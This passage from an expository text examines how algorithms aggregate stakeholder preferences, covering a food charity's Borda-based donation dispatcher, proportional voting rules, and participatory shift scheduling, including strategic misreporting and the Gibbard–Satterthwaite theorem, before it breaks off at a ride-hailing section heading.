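When a donation comes in, each of the 23 models ranks every organisation that could take it, and the software combines the rankings with the Borda rule. People who had left the study early still had a vote through their models. The dispatcher sees the twelve organisations with the most points, each group's average ranking of them, and the characteristics that make each one stand out. The dispatcher then makes the final choice.

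The participants did not want equal votes. All but one thought that a group's influence should depend on its role, and the researchers used the average of the weights that they proposed. Each group received its share of 100 votes, divided equally among its members:

| Group | Votes | People | Votes per person | Group's share if everyone counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | 3 | 15.3 | 13% |
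| Recipient organisations | 24 | 8 | 3.0 | 35% |
| Volunteers | 19 | 6 | 3.2 | 26% |
| Donors | 11 | 6 | 1.8 | 26% |

One employee's ranking therefore counted more than eight times as much as one donor's. Of the 15 participants, 13 gave the staff the most weight, because staff run the operation and know every part of it. Fourteen put the donors last or joint last, and the donors themselves agreed, since their involvement ends when the food leaves the building.

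Every participant had an equal say in how much weight each vote should carry. This was reasonable, since weighting that say would have required someone to choose those weights too. But the participants, who included the charity's staff, were volunteers who liked the charity enough to give it several hours. They justified the weights mainly by how well people knew the operation. If they had weighted votes by how much a decision affects someone, the people who eat the food, who had no votes, would probably have come first.

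Lee and colleagues say they left these clients out partly because clients generally don't know how the food reaches them, and so could not easily judge the effects on drivers and donors. The charity also had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons, and some lack regular access to email or a phone. The researchers relied on the staff of recipient organisations to speak for them. The practical reasons are fair, but the argument about knowledge is weaker, because donors also knew little about what happened after the food left them, and they received 11 votes. Clients may also know better than anyone what it is like when a pantry has had no delivery for six weeks, even if they know nothing about dispatching.

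The staff had more influence than their 46 votes gave them, because a dispatcher could pick any of the twelve organisations on the screen or overrule the list. The staff's models weighted travel time and the date of the last donation much more heavily than anything else, while the other groups spread their weight more evenly. One volunteer, who cared most about poverty, income and access to food, trusted the charity less after seeing the staff's models, although she still considered the algorithm fair.

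Participants liked the Borda rule, and some called it democratic. This is weak evidence for the rule, because the researchers had explained no other. When asked about alternatives, three participants struggled to think of any.

### The test on past donations

The researchers ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations the charity handled between March and August 2018, and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation gets them all.

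| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate of the areas served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in those areas | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

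The algorithm did better than the dispatchers on both need and distance, so the conflict between the two that had motivated the project did not appear. This is probably because the dispatchers had been choosing partly out of habit, which left room to improve on both. A charity that had already made these easy gains would face the trade-off.

Much of the improvement in the Gini index comes from no longer favouring familiar names, which doesn't require voting. When the researchers tested a lottery that gave each donation to a random eligible organisation, its Gini index was 32, lower than the algorithm's. The poverty figures are better evidence that the participants' preferences had an effect, because the lottery would serve areas with the same poverty rates as the recipients overall, and the dispatchers' choices had followed those rates closely. But the researchers did not compare the algorithm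 with a formula written by the staff alone, or with the same 23 models under equal weights, so the study can't show that letting stakeholders vote led to better decisions than a competent manager would have made with a simple formula.

A simulation on old records also can't show how people would react. A pantry might turn down food the algorithm sent it. Volunteers might ignore a trip to an unfamiliar area, and dispatchers might keep choosing familiar names from the list of twelve. Some long trips in the records may have had good reasons that the data didn't include, such as a full fridge at a nearer pantry. The simulation excluded an organisation only if it didn't handle that type of food or wouldn't be open for at least two hours before 6 p.m.

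It is unclear whether dispatchers ever used the system in their daily work. The researchers built it into the charity's existing software and said their next step was to deploy it in the field. Two years later, *Computational Perspectives on Democracy* (Kahng, 2021), a thesis by another member of the team, still described deployment as a goal. Procaccia's 2026 lecture presents the results on historical data and mentions no later use.

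### When a closed pantry changes the winner

Borda violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the hospital and bus company examples showed. This matters more for a food charity than for a committee that votes once, because the charity's list of options changes with the type of food and the time of day.

Suppose three organisations, X, Y and Z, can take a donation. The recipients, volunteers and donors, who together hold 54 votes, all rank them X, Y, Z. The staff, who hold 46 votes, rank them Y, Z, X. The table shows the Borda points.

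| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 votes for X, Y, Z | 108 | 54 | 0 |
| 46 votes for Y, Z, X | 0 | 92 | 46 |
| Total | 108 | 146 | 46 |

Y gets the food. Now suppose Z closes early that day and the software removes it from the list. X then beats Y by 54 to 46. Which of them gets the food depends on whether Z is open, even though Z came last and nobody has changed their mind about X and Y.

With a long list, a single closure rarely has this effect. Removing one organisation can change the gap between two others by at most one point per vote, or 100 points across all the votes. The highest possible score with the 380 organisations in the charity's database is 37,900, so only near-ties would flip. But the filters can remove dozens of organisations at once, and the models would barely distinguish between several pantries in the same neighbourhood, much like the two versions of the bus company's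 tracker. The stakes for any one donation are low, and the dispatcher also sees the runners-up. A system that acted on the Borda winner without showing anyone the alternatives would need more care. The same problem appears in the training of language models.

### Voting on noisy predictions

The best argument for using Borda here is that the votes are predictions, and some are wrong. Kahng asks which voting rules would probably give the same result on the predicted rankings as on people's true rankings. The analysis assumes that each predicted ranking is a distorted copy of that person's true one, and that each pair of options in the wrong order makes a prediction less likely by a constant factor. Under this assumption, predictions often swap neighbours in a ranking but seldom reverse options that are far apart.

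For example, suppose 100 voters rank 40 organisations. Of these voters, 55 rank X first and Y second, and 45 rank Y first and X last, so a majority prefers X. If the models that predict their rankings swap two neighbouring organisations 20% of the time, about 11 of the 55 models will wrongly put Y ahead of X. Hardly any of the other 45 models will make the opposite mistake, because X and Y are 39 places apart in those rankings. Y therefore wins by about 56 to 44 on the predicted rankings.

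Kahng proves that this can happen to any rule that follows the majority order when majorities form no cycle. Adding voters doesn't help, and in the worst cases makes the mistake almost certain. With Borda, if the true scores of two options are far enough apart, the chance of putting them in the wrong order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows.

The theorem is useful, but it shows only that Borda on predicted rankings will usually agree with Borda on the true ones. In the example, Y already wins under Borda on the true rankings, by 3,845 points to 2,145, so prediction errors are unlikely to change the result. Someone who thinks the majority's choice should win will say that Borda sends the food to the wrong place with either set of rankings. Borda is robust because it counts how far apart people rank two options, but this also makes its result depend on which other options are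 on the list.

The guarantee also assumes that the models' errors are independent and that every vote has the same weight. The charity's models all used the same few characteristics, so if those left out something important, the models would tend to make the same mistakes. The votes also had unequal weights, with 15 votes for each employee and fewer than 2 for each donor, so the 23 models cancel out independent errors only about as well as 12 equally weighted models would. Kahng puts the accuracy of the charity's models at about 90%, higher than the 83% average on the new comparisons, though the two figures may come from different tests.

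### Averaging everyone into one model

The charity could run 23 models for each donation because a dispatcher can wait a few seconds. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier system built from about 18 million pairwise comparisons by 1.3 million people. The comparisons came from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A car about to crash has no time to run 1.3 million models, so the researchers first learned a linear model of each person and then averaged the weights into a single model of society.

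With a single model, the choice of voting rule stops mattering. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the option with the highest average score wins or ties for first place under practically every common rule, including plurality and Borda. The problem with the closed pantry also disappears, because an option's score doesn't depend on which others are available.

Averaging avoids Arrow's theorem by using the strength of people's preferences. This requires comparing that strength between people, which is easy to overlook here. A random utility model with a fixed amount of error gives larger weights to a person who answers very consistently than to one who wavers, so consistent people count for more in the average unless someone rescales the weights first.

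Minorities can also lose almost all their influence. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) study a population of two groups, each with uniform preferences. They treat each group's weights as a direction in space and use the angle between the two directions to measure how much the groups disagree. If the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, groups at 90° disagree about half of all pairs of options, and groups at 180° disagree about all of them.

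Suppose that the minority makes up 30% of voters. The table shows how often it gets its way when the groups disagree.

| Angle between the groups | Share of pairs they disagree about | Disagreements the minority wins under averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it does worst when the groups are furthest apart, which is when protection matters most. This happens because opposing weights partly cancel when they are averaged. If 70% of people want food to go to large organisations and 30% want it to go to small ones, the average model still favours large ones, but with a smaller weight. If no other factor counts, the size of that weight doesn't affect the ranking, so large organisations win every time.

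Tactical answers make this worse. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average matches its own true preference. Feffer and colleagues show that there may be no stable pair of reports, and that when there is one, the majority wins every disagreement. Their model assumes that each group acts together and states its weights directly. This is unlikely in an online survey of strangers but more plausible in a workplace, where a management team or a union can coordinate its answers.

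Feffer and colleagues point out that switching to Borda does not necessarily solve this. Lee and colleagues consider manipulation virtually impossible in their system, because each model takes part in many unpredictable decisions and nobody can foresee its effects. That seems right for a single donation. But recipient organisations compete for the food, and a large pantry could benefit a little from every decision by claiming that size matters. It would not gain much with about three votes out of 100.

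The bias towards majorities also appears in real data. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) groups Moral Machine answers by country, because 13 comparisons per person are too few to model individuals accurately. A single model trained on everyone's combined answers performed much like approval voting, which picks the option with the widest support. According to the paper, this suggests that combining the data favours majority opinions.

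### A proportional share of many decisions

Somebody has to lose a single vote, but over thousands of decisions a minority with 30% of the votes could get its way about 30% of the time. Researchers had already designed voting rules that aim for this, but it was unclear whether a fixed formula could achieve it. A fixed formula is practical because a charity or an employer can publish it and anyone can check it.

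In May 2026, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, in *The End Justifies the Mean*, showed that one can. Their rule, the angular mean, chooses the direction that minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to people's directions. If the directions of a 70% majority and a 30% minority are 120° apart, the chosen direction is 36° from the majority's, or 30% of the way to the minority's. The minority then wins 30% of the disagreements, compared with 21% under ordinary averaging.

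With more than two groups, the guarantee is that a group with a share α of the voters will agree with the collective ranking on at least a share α of all pairs in the long run. Baharav and colleagues prove this by showing that the angular mean is never more than (1 − α) × 180° from that group's direction. For a 30% group the limit is 126°, which corresponds to agreement on 30% of pairs. The proof assumes that the options' characteristics are spread evenly in all directions. Real characteristics are not spread this way, since areas with high poverty also tend to have low incomes, but the rule stayed proportional when the researchers tested it on less regular data.

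The researchers also tested several rules on models of 19 participants from the food charity. Because the participants had equal votes, each was entitled to a collective ranking that agreed with their own on about 5% of pairs. The researchers then repeated the test using only the two characteristics that produced the most disagreement. The percentages below, derived from their results, show how often the least satisfied participant agreed with the collective ranking.

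| Rule | All characteristics | The two most divisive characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | about 58% | 10% |
| Borda | about 58% | 9% |
| Angular mean | about 58% | 15% |
| Proportional Sequential Borda | about 58% | 30% |

The choice of rule hardly mattered for the real charity. Its participants disagreed about how to weight each factor, but nearly all of them wanted to send food to poorer areas and avoid long drives. The choice matters more for groups as divided as the bus company's. When the researchers picked out small sets of voters with sharply opposed views, averaging and Borda often gave someone less than a proportional share, while the angular mean did not. But with two characteristics, Borda protected the least satisfied voter better than the angular mean in two of the three main datasets, those on driverless cars and kidney donation.

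Proportional Sequential Borda, which another researcher proposed in 2025, did best. It gives first place to the Borda winner, reduces each voter's weight according to how much they contributed to that win, and fills the next place in the same way. This makes each individual ranking close to proportional. No fixed formula can guarantee that, because if two opposed groups rank only two organisations, one group must lose completely. The gap shrinks quickly as the list gets longer. The drawback of the sequential rule is that it can't be written as one set of weights.

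The guarantee is modest. Tossing a coin for every pair would agree with each person half the time, which is ten times what one participant in 19 is entitled to. The angular mean sometimes works rather like a coin toss. Suppose size and waiting time are the only two characteristics, and neither the 70% who want large organisations nor the 30% who want small ones care how long an organisation has waited for food. The angular mean then gives size a weight of 0.59 and waiting time a weight of 0.81. It could favour long waits or short ones, because the votes don't determine which. Each group gets its share because the ranking depends mostly on waiting time, which neither group cares about.

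Agreement on pairs is also an odd measure for a charity that sends each donation to one organisation. A group could agree with 30% of the pairs in every ranking and never see its first choice win. Drawing one participant's model at random for each donation, a method known as random dictatorship, would fix this because each group would decide its share of the donations. It would also give nobody a reason to misreport. Feffer and colleagues discuss the method but warn that it has serious shortcomings. At the charity, some donations would depend entirely on the model that predicted one volunteer's answers 56% of the time.

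## Shift scheduling from workers' stated preferences

Most participants at the food charity had nothing to gain from their answers, because the food went to someone else. A shift worker who states her preferred hours is asking for something for herself, and a colleague may want the same hours. A scheduling system therefore has to learn what each worker wants, and its designers have to decide how far to trust workers' reports.

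### Two models for each of 25 workers

Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021), in *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, recruited 25 shift workers through Reddit and Facebook. Their average age was 29, their average pay was about $14 an hour, and 11 worked in fast food. Each worker used a web tool while a researcher watched over a video call.

The workers began by rating and ranking the tasks their employers could give them. Of the eighteen who worked as cashiers, six liked that task best, five liked it least, and seven put it somewhere in between. An employer would therefore often be wrong to assume that a cashier disliked the work. One cashier enjoyed solving customers' problems, while another found rude customers stressful.

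Workers first chose which characteristics mattered to them and stated how important each one was, then answered the comparisons. The tool then built two models for each worker, using the same random utility method as the food charity.

| | Schedule model | Fairness model |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of two schedules do you prefer? | Which of two workers should get this shift? |
| Characteristics | Shift type (day, start time and length); total hours; weekdays only; weekdays and weekends; same days each week; same number of days each week | Reliability; performance; fewer hours than requested; limited availability, for example because of childcare; fewer preferred shifts; volunteering for unpopular shifts; seniority |
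| Average number of comparisons | 28 | 34 |
| Accuracy on answers left out of training | 56% | 84% |
| Workers who chose the learned weights over their own stated weights | 15 of 25 | 21 of 25 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the schedule models had learned very little. The workers wanted very different schedules, and almost every characteristic was the most important one for at least one worker. These differences do not explain the low accuracy, because each worker had a separate model.

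Unsettled preferences among the workers seem unlikely to be the whole explanation. If they were, workers shown the same pair of schedules twice would contradict themselves nearly half the time. Lee and colleagues report no such test, but people who could explain why they wanted particular days were probably not that inconsistent.

The form of the model probably also made shift preferences harder to predict. A parent might want more hours only if they fall on weekdays, when the children are at school, and a linear model with a single weight for total hours can't express this. Lee and colleagues suggest trying models that allow for such conditions. Fairness choices were probably easier to predict because many workers followed a simple order. They considered reliability and performance first, then need, and used seniority or volunteering mainly to break ties.

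### Acting on a model that is right 56% of the time

Suppose a system chooses between two possible schedules for a worker every week. With 56% accuracy, it would pick the one she prefers in about 29 weeks of the year, compared with 26 if it chose at random. Some mistakes would matter little to her, because accuracy gives an error between two nearly equal schedules the same weight as a serious one. But a system this inaccurate should not overrule a worker who asks for a different schedule.

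The average may also hide large differences between workers. The paper gives the accuracy as 55.64 ± 0.17%, but 0.17 is too small a spread for 25 people who answered about 28 questions each. The intended figure is probably 17 percentage points. If so, some workers' schedule models were useful and others did worse than guessing, and an employer would need to check each model before using it.

Asking workers to approve the models of their preferences is not a good enough check on the models' accuracy. Fifteen of the 25 workers preferred the learned schedule weights to the ones they had stated, but Lee and colleagues note that workers judged the weights by whether they looked right and paid less attention to accuracy. One worker had said at the start that total hours and a constant number of days mattered most to her. In her learned model, working only on weekdays ranked first and total hours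 second to last. She agreed with the model and said the exercise had shown her what was important to her.

She may well have discovered something, because comparing whole schedules forces people to make trade-offs they can avoid when rating each characteristic separately. But a model that barely predicts a person's choices can also produce plausible weights by accident. On average, the weights for working on particular days rose after the comparisons, while those for shift type and for a consistent pattern fell. The weight on total hours hardly changed for many workers, probably because their income depends on their hours. The researchers concentrated on workers who had accepted their learned models, which leaves out those who looked at the new weights and disagreed.

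The fairness models are accurate enough to be useful, for instance in deciding who gets a shift that several people want. But most workers gave the greatest weight to reliability and performance, which a manager would usually rate. A rule that the workers chose could therefore leave much of the decision to the manager's opinion of them.

### What the managers wanted

Lee and colleagues intended managers to consult the models when drawing up schedules, rather than having the models vote as the food charity did. They interviewed three fast-food managers about the idea. A working-paper version, *Participatory Algorithmic Management for Worker Well-Being* (Lee, Nigam and colleagues, 2021), gives a fuller account of these interviews.

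None of the three managers is reported as objecting to the tool. They all made schedules by hand and tracked preferences through phone notes, a paper file or conversations, so they welcomed the help. However, they had seen only screenshots and sample schedules, and the researchers could not recruit managers who already used scheduling software. The participant who most clearly wanted a human to stay in charge was a worker, because she expected more empathy from a person.

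The managers did see a difficulty in combining the preferences. One asked what would happen if all the staff wanted the same thing. They also defined fairness differently. One took it to mean that nobody got their preferred tasks more than twice a month, another that people's availability was respected, and the third that hours were spread as equally as possible. All three liked rotating whose preferences came first and leaned towards satisfying everyone equally over maximizing total satisfaction. One added that it would be fairest to try several schedules and ask the employees about them. That is probably also the safest way to use the schedule models, given their accuracy.

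### Points within fixed rules

A group at the Technical University of Munich built a system that adds up preferences, the approach the three managers had leaned away from. In *Accommodating Employee Preferences in Algorithmic Worker-Workplace Allocation* (Haid, Stohrer and colleagues, 2022), each worker chooses between two versions of each of four job characteristics, and then divides 100 points among the four. The paper gives this example:

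| Characteristic | Worker's choice | Points | Job A | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Strategic planning | 40 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Team | Working with outside partners | 25 | Yes | No | No |
| Travel | Rarely | 20 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Type of work | Coordinating and communicating | 15 | Yes | No | No |
| Score | | | 100 | 0 | 60 |

The program then looks for the roster with the highest total:

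*total = sum of each worker's score for every job that the roster gives that worker*

The program considers only rosters that satisfy several hard constraints. Every job needs someone with the right qualifications, nobody can do two jobs in one shift, absent workers stay off the roster, and each person's hours must fall between a minimum and a maximum. Rotation between jobs, which employers often use to reduce physical strain, is a soft constraint. The program favors rosters that include it but may choose one that doesn't. The 2022 model has no separate ergonomic rule.

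This design always puts the employer's staffing requirements first and uses workers' preferences only to choose among the rosters that meet them, so it doesn't assign relative weights to the stakeholders' preferences. Workers have more influence when more rosters meet the requirements, and the employer can increase that number by training more people or by hiring.

Giving everyone 100 points also simply assumes that a point is worth the same to each worker. A worker who would be happy with almost any roster has as many points as one whose childcare depends on the result. Because the program maximises the total, it would choose a roster that scores 100 for one worker and 20 for another over one that scores 55 for each.

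Haid, Berchtel and colleagues (2024), in *Development of human-centered scheduling in logistics*, tried the system with 15 workers in the packing and dispatch department of a hinge manufacturer. The average score was 78.5 out of 100, but the workers' average ratings of the schedule were only 2.9 to 3.4 out of 5. Most of them liked changing jobs every day, but the program could not find a roster that allowed this, so the researchers relaxed the limit on staying in one job to two or three days, depending on the worker. The only person trained for the storage job got it every day, although he hadn't asked for it. The workers never worked this schedule, but compared it on paper with the supervisor's usual one. Their main complaint was the lack of rotation.

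A second trial, with 32 surgeons in a Munich hospital, went better. A doctor who planned the roster by hand had met 65 of 69 requests for days off and 15 of 26 requests for particular shifts. The program met all 69 and 22 of the 26. Six doctors had more of their requests met, and nobody had fewer. However, the program placed doctors below their qualification level 21 times, compared with 17 by hand, because its formula did not penalize this. It also lacked information that the planner had. For example, one doctor wanted to work two weekends in a row to keep the other two free, but the program spread the weekends out evenly. This hospital also used the manual schedule.

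### How a worker can gain by misreporting

Dividing points gives workers an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose two workers bid points on a free weekend and on morning shifts, and the higher bid wins each. Worker 1 values the weekend at 60 points and mornings at 40, while Worker 2 values them at 70 and 30.

If both workers bid honestly, worker 2 gets the weekend and worker 1 gets the mornings. Worker 1 would rather have the weekend, and can take it by bidding 90 points on it and 10 on the mornings, which leaves worker 2 with the mornings. Worker 2 can then bid 95 on the weekend next time. Each has only 100 points, so the contest ends with both putting all their points on the weekend. Nobody can then tell from the bids how much each worker wants it.

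The table shows what each worker gets, measured by their true values. It also includes the result if one of them simply chooses first.

| Procedure | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bid honestly | Mornings, 40 | Weekend, 70 | 110 |
| Worker 1 bids 90 and 10 | Weekend, 60 | Mornings, 30 | 90 |
| Both bid 100 for the weekend, and a coin toss decides who gets it | 50 on average | 50 on average | 100 |
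| Worker 1 chooses first | Weekend, 60 | Mornings, 30 | 90 |
| Worker 2 chooses first | Mornings, 40 | Weekend, 70 | 110 |

A program that maximises total points, like the one in Munich, can be manipulated in the same way. With honest reports, giving worker 2 the weekend scores 110 and giving it to worker 1 scores 90. After worker 1 exaggerates, giving it to worker 2 scores 80 and giving it to worker 1 scores 120, so worker 1 gets the weekend. The total the manager sees rises from 110 to 120, but the true total falls from 110 to 90. High preference scores are therefore poor evidence that a system satisfies people, unless those people reported honestly.

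### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A cleverer way of counting points would not remove the problem in general. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that a strategy-proof rule for choosing one outcome from people's rankings must have a dictator if it accepts every possible ranking and at least three outcomes can win. A dictator is a person whose favourite among the possible winners is always chosen.

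The proof is short for two workers and three rosters, A, B and C, each of which can win. It relies on two facts about strategy-proof rules of this kind:

- The rule never picks a roster if both workers prefer the same other one.
- A winning roster still wins if a worker changes her ranking without moving any other roster above it. Otherwise she could gain by misreporting, either before the change or after it.

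Suppose worker 1 ranks the rosters A, B, C and worker 2 ranks them B, A, C. Both prefer A to C, so C cannot win. Suppose A wins. Now suppose worker 2 ranks them B, C, A instead. B cannot win, because worker 2 could then gain by reporting this ranking when their true ranking is B, A, C. C cannot win either, because both workers prefer B to C. So A still wins, even though worker 2 ranks it last. By the second fact, A wins whenever worker 1 ranks it first.

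Worker 2 can't have the same power over B or C, because both workers' favourites would then have to win. Repeating the argument with other pairs of rosters therefore shows that worker 1 has the same power over B and C, which makes worker 1 a dictator. If B had won at the start, worker 2 would be the dictator.

The theorem assumes that people may rank whole rosters in any order. But a worker who cares only about her own shifts is indifferent between rosters that differ only in her colleagues' shifts. When preferences are restricted in this way, a strategy-proof rule can let more than one person influence the roster.

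### Choosing in order of seniority

Under one such rule, the longest-serving worker picks her shifts for the month, the next picks from what is left, and so on. Nobody can gain by lying, because the preferences a worker reports don't affect what the people ahead of her take, and she gets her favourite of the remaining options if she reports truthfully. The most senior worker decides her own shifts, but the others still have real choices.

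The seniority rule ignores how strongly workers want particular shifts. In the table, the total is 110 if worker 2 chooses first and 90 if worker 1 does, regardless of which worker is senior. The newest workers also lose out every month, because they get the nights and weekends nobody else wanted. The workers in the 2021 study gave seniority the lowest weight of all the fairness characteristics. They were mostly young, and full-time workers gave seniority more weight than part-time workers did (0.30 versus 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1).

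A lottery or a monthly rotation can replace seniority, and rotation is close to what the three managers suggested. The rule remains strategy-proof as long as the order doesn't depend on what people ask for. Letting workers take turns picking one shift at a time would spread the good shifts more evenly within a month, but it would bring back the incentive to misreport. Someone whose favourite is an unpopular Tuesday shift could take a popular Saturday first and return for the Tuesday later.

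Without an agreed order, something arbitrary may decide who gets which shift. Rosen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A preference‐integrated optimization system for medical physics shift scheduling*, describe how medical physicists at the University of Michigan used to sign up for shifts in a shared calendar, first come, first served. Those who saw the sign-up email early took the best shifts, leaving the rest to colleagues busy with clinical work.

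### What people do when they can ask

The theorem shows that incentives to misreport are hard to avoid, but it doesn't show that people act on them. In a German retirement community, staff asked for too little rather than too much. *Design and Appropriation of Computer-supported Self-scheduling Practices in Healthcare Shift Work* (Uhde, Laschke and Hassenzahl, 2021) describes a nine-month study of one care team that was given an app for requesting time off. Staff could make three requests a month, and later five. Five of the 16 team members made none, while one made 26, more than the combined total of ten of her colleagues.

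Some workers made few requests because they had few plans. Others held back because they worried about how asking would look. One woman saw her partner only every second weekend but made just one request in the whole period. She didn't expect her colleagues to mind, but said she was too proud to ask for time off for something like a trip to a Christmas market. Both team leaders had to urge people to ask for more. A program that assumes workers who make few requests have few preferences would give those who hold back the worst shifts.

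The team also never used the app's tool for settling clashes. People looked at what others had asked for and moved their own appointments, or found cover from another team. A Muslim colleague volunteered for the late shift at Christmas. Management had chosen this team for its good atmosphere, so its experience is weak evidence about places where colleagues distrust each other. *Experiential Benefits of Interactive Conflict Negotiation Practices in Computer-Supported Shift Planning* (Uhde, Laschke and Hassenzahl, 2022) describes an earlier attempt to have more than 70 nurses fill in most of the roster themselves. After a while the nurses left shifts uncovered and stopped resolving conflicts, and the head nurse went back to the old process.

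The Michigan physicists replaced their sign-up calendar with a program. Every two months, each physicist gives every half-day slot a mark: 2 for a slot they want, 1 for one they don't mind, 0.5 for one they would rather avoid, and 0 if they are unavailable. The program adds a penalty for each assigned shift:

*penalty = log₁₀(1 ÷ mark)*

A shift in a slot marked 0.5 (disliked) lowers the schedule's score by about 0.3, one in a slot marked 1 (neutral) leaves it unchanged, and one in a slot marked 2 (preferred) raises it by about 0.3. Moving one physicist from a disliked slot to a neutral one therefore counts as much as moving another from a neutral slot to a preferred one. From January 2024 to February 2026, the program assigned 4,980 shifts to 23 physicists, with 95% in slots the physicist had not marked as disliked and none in slots marked unavailable.

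This is the best evidence here that such a system can work day to day, since the division used its schedules. But the 95% includes slots that were only marked as available, and the researchers had no figures from the old method to compare it with. Workers can also benefit from misreporting their preferences. A physicist who dislikes Friday afternoons can mark them as unavailable and will never get one. Her total workload stays the same, because each person has a fixed target, but her colleagues will work more Friday afternoons.

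Following workers' preferences may not be good for them, even when those preferences are honest. *The Time-Varying Effect of Participatory Shift Scheduling on Working Hour Characteristics* (Turunen, Karhula and colleagues, 2022) followed about 16,500 Finnish hospital employees from 2015 to 2019, some of whom began entering their own shifts into a shared plan. Those who did worked more long hours and more weekends than those who did not. Their days lost to short sickness absences rose by 0.2 in the second year after the change and by 0.8 in the third, increases the researchers consider negligible.

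Some wards also used software that warned about problems such as too little rest between shifts, and the adverse effects were smaller there. Employees chose whether to act on the warnings, so those who did may already have been more careful. Still, the result supports making rest periods a hard constraint, since workers may give them up to get more days off in a row.

### Options that nobody offered

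A system can satisfy every preference it asks about and still leave out what matters most to people. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) illustrates this with San Francisco's school system, where an algorithm assigned children according to their families' rankings. Families could rank any of 72 elementary schools, but some had no car or school bus to reach most of them. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, which they could not express by ranking the existing schools. The school board voted in 2018 to stop using the system and redesign it.

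The retirement community's app also gave staff no way to ask for what they most wanted, which was to see the roster earlier. Management didn't want to commit to staff it might not need, since funding for a resident stops on the day the resident dies or leaves, so it released the roster only about two weeks ahead. This passed part of the financial risk to workers, who put off making private plans. Workers and management can both want early release. In the interviews for *I don’t think there’s necessarily a one size fits all*, nurses, managers and directors all wanted it, the directors because it helped them fill vacant shifts without expensive agency staff.

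Robertson and Salehi would still use preferences, and they accept that combining them can build trust where people have fairly equal power. They propose asking people about the system's rules as well as its results, and letting them discuss the options before these are final. An employer could do much of this cheaply by adding an open question to the form and publishing the answers. Whether anything changes would still depend on the employer, except where a works council has a legal right to co-decide schedules.

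### Preferences that fit bad conditions

People who have never had a choice may learn to want what they can get. Philosophers call such preferences adaptive, and they are a problem for any method that takes answers at face value. One worker in the 2021 study said her manager handed her the schedule. Lee and colleagues suggest that workers like her may never have had a chance to form preferences about scheduling. A model trained on her answers could then help justify giving workers no say in their schedules.

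Ignoring what a worker says would be worse, because someone else would then decide what she really wants. A better response is to show workers schedules that their employer has never offered, let them try some, and ask again. Minimum standards for rest and notice also help, because they protect people who have learned not to ask. The pairwise comparisons may have helped some workers recognize what they want, since one planned to raise her newly discovered preferences with her manager.

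Preferences also change for ordinary reasons, such as a new baby or a second job. In *Can worker preferences be encoded in algorithmic management tools?* (Institute for the Future of Work, 2024), Charlotte Unruh, a philosopher who worked on the Munich system, borrows the phrase "fossilised preference models" for models trained on old answers. If one worker in 20 has such a change each month, nearly half the models will be out of date after a year.

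The Michigan system collects new marks every two months, so it doesn't have to assume that preferences are stable. This is practical because the form takes only a few clicks. Repeating 28 comparisons for a model that is right 56% of the time would be much harder to justify. The 2021 study questioned each worker in a single session, so it can't show whether the learned weights would have lasted a month.

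### Privacy and the right to choose

A list of preferred hours can reveal a worker's religion, illness or custody arrangement. The Munich trials replaced names with ID codes, but at the hinge factory the company could still trace the data to individuals, which it needed to do to tell them their shifts. In *Algorithmic Scheduling in Industry* (Unruh, Haid and colleagues, 2022), the Munich group warns that workers may find it hard to consent freely when their employer asks for such data.

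Collecting less data helps, but it can leave out information that workers want to share. The retirement community's app deliberately had no space for reasons, because its designers wanted colleagues to talk in person and decide for themselves how much to tell and to whom. Some staff also wrote their requests in the old paper notebook so that they could add a reason, because they feared that others would not take an unexplained request seriously. Earlier research had found that healthcare workers want to settle conflicting requests according to need, which is difficult if nobody explains why they need the day.

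Unruh also argues that a system can reduce workers' autonomy even when it gives them what they want. If it predicts their preferences from data and acts on the prediction, it takes the choice away from them, even if the prediction is accurate. Letting workers enter their preferences is better, but a worker who cares about her shift pattern gains little from a form that covers only tasks. The form also gives her no say in whether the employer should use the system.

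Healthcare workers seem to value that involvement for its own sake. In an online experiment, Uhde and colleagues asked 94 of them to imagine a conflict over time off. Those who read about colleagues settling it among themselves expected better well-being, fairness and team spirit than those who read about a program deciding it. Real negotiations take time and can go badly, especially for people who find it hard to ask for time off, so a sensible arrangement would let the program fill the shifts nobody minds and leave the contested ones to the team.

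## Ride-hailing and delivery platforms: dividing gains among drivers, customers and the company

Ride-hailing and delivery platforms such as Uber and DoorDash assign work job by job, thousands of times a day, rather than through a monthly shift schedule. Each assignment affects a driver, a customer and the company.

Suppose a customer requests a ride that pays the driver £10. One driver is two minutes away and has earned £22 an hour so far today. Another is six minutes away and has earned £9 an hour. Sending the nearer driver saves the customer four minutes and saves some fuel, while sending the other gives £10 to someone who has earned much less. The dispatch algorithm has to choose, and its choices over a day amount to a formula like this one:

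*score = a × drivers' income − b × customers' waiting time + c × company revenue*

Whoever sets *a*, *b* and *c* decides how many minutes of waiting count as much as a pound for a driver. The formula is therefore an aggregation rule, even if nobody voted on it. A company that maximises revenue alone sets *a* and *b* to zero, so low pay and long waits matter only if they make drivers or customers leave. Lesmana, Zhang and Bei, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in On-Demand Ridesourcing*, point out that maximising the total value of trips can leave some drivers with too few trips or with ones they don't want.

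### Three drivers and three welfare functions

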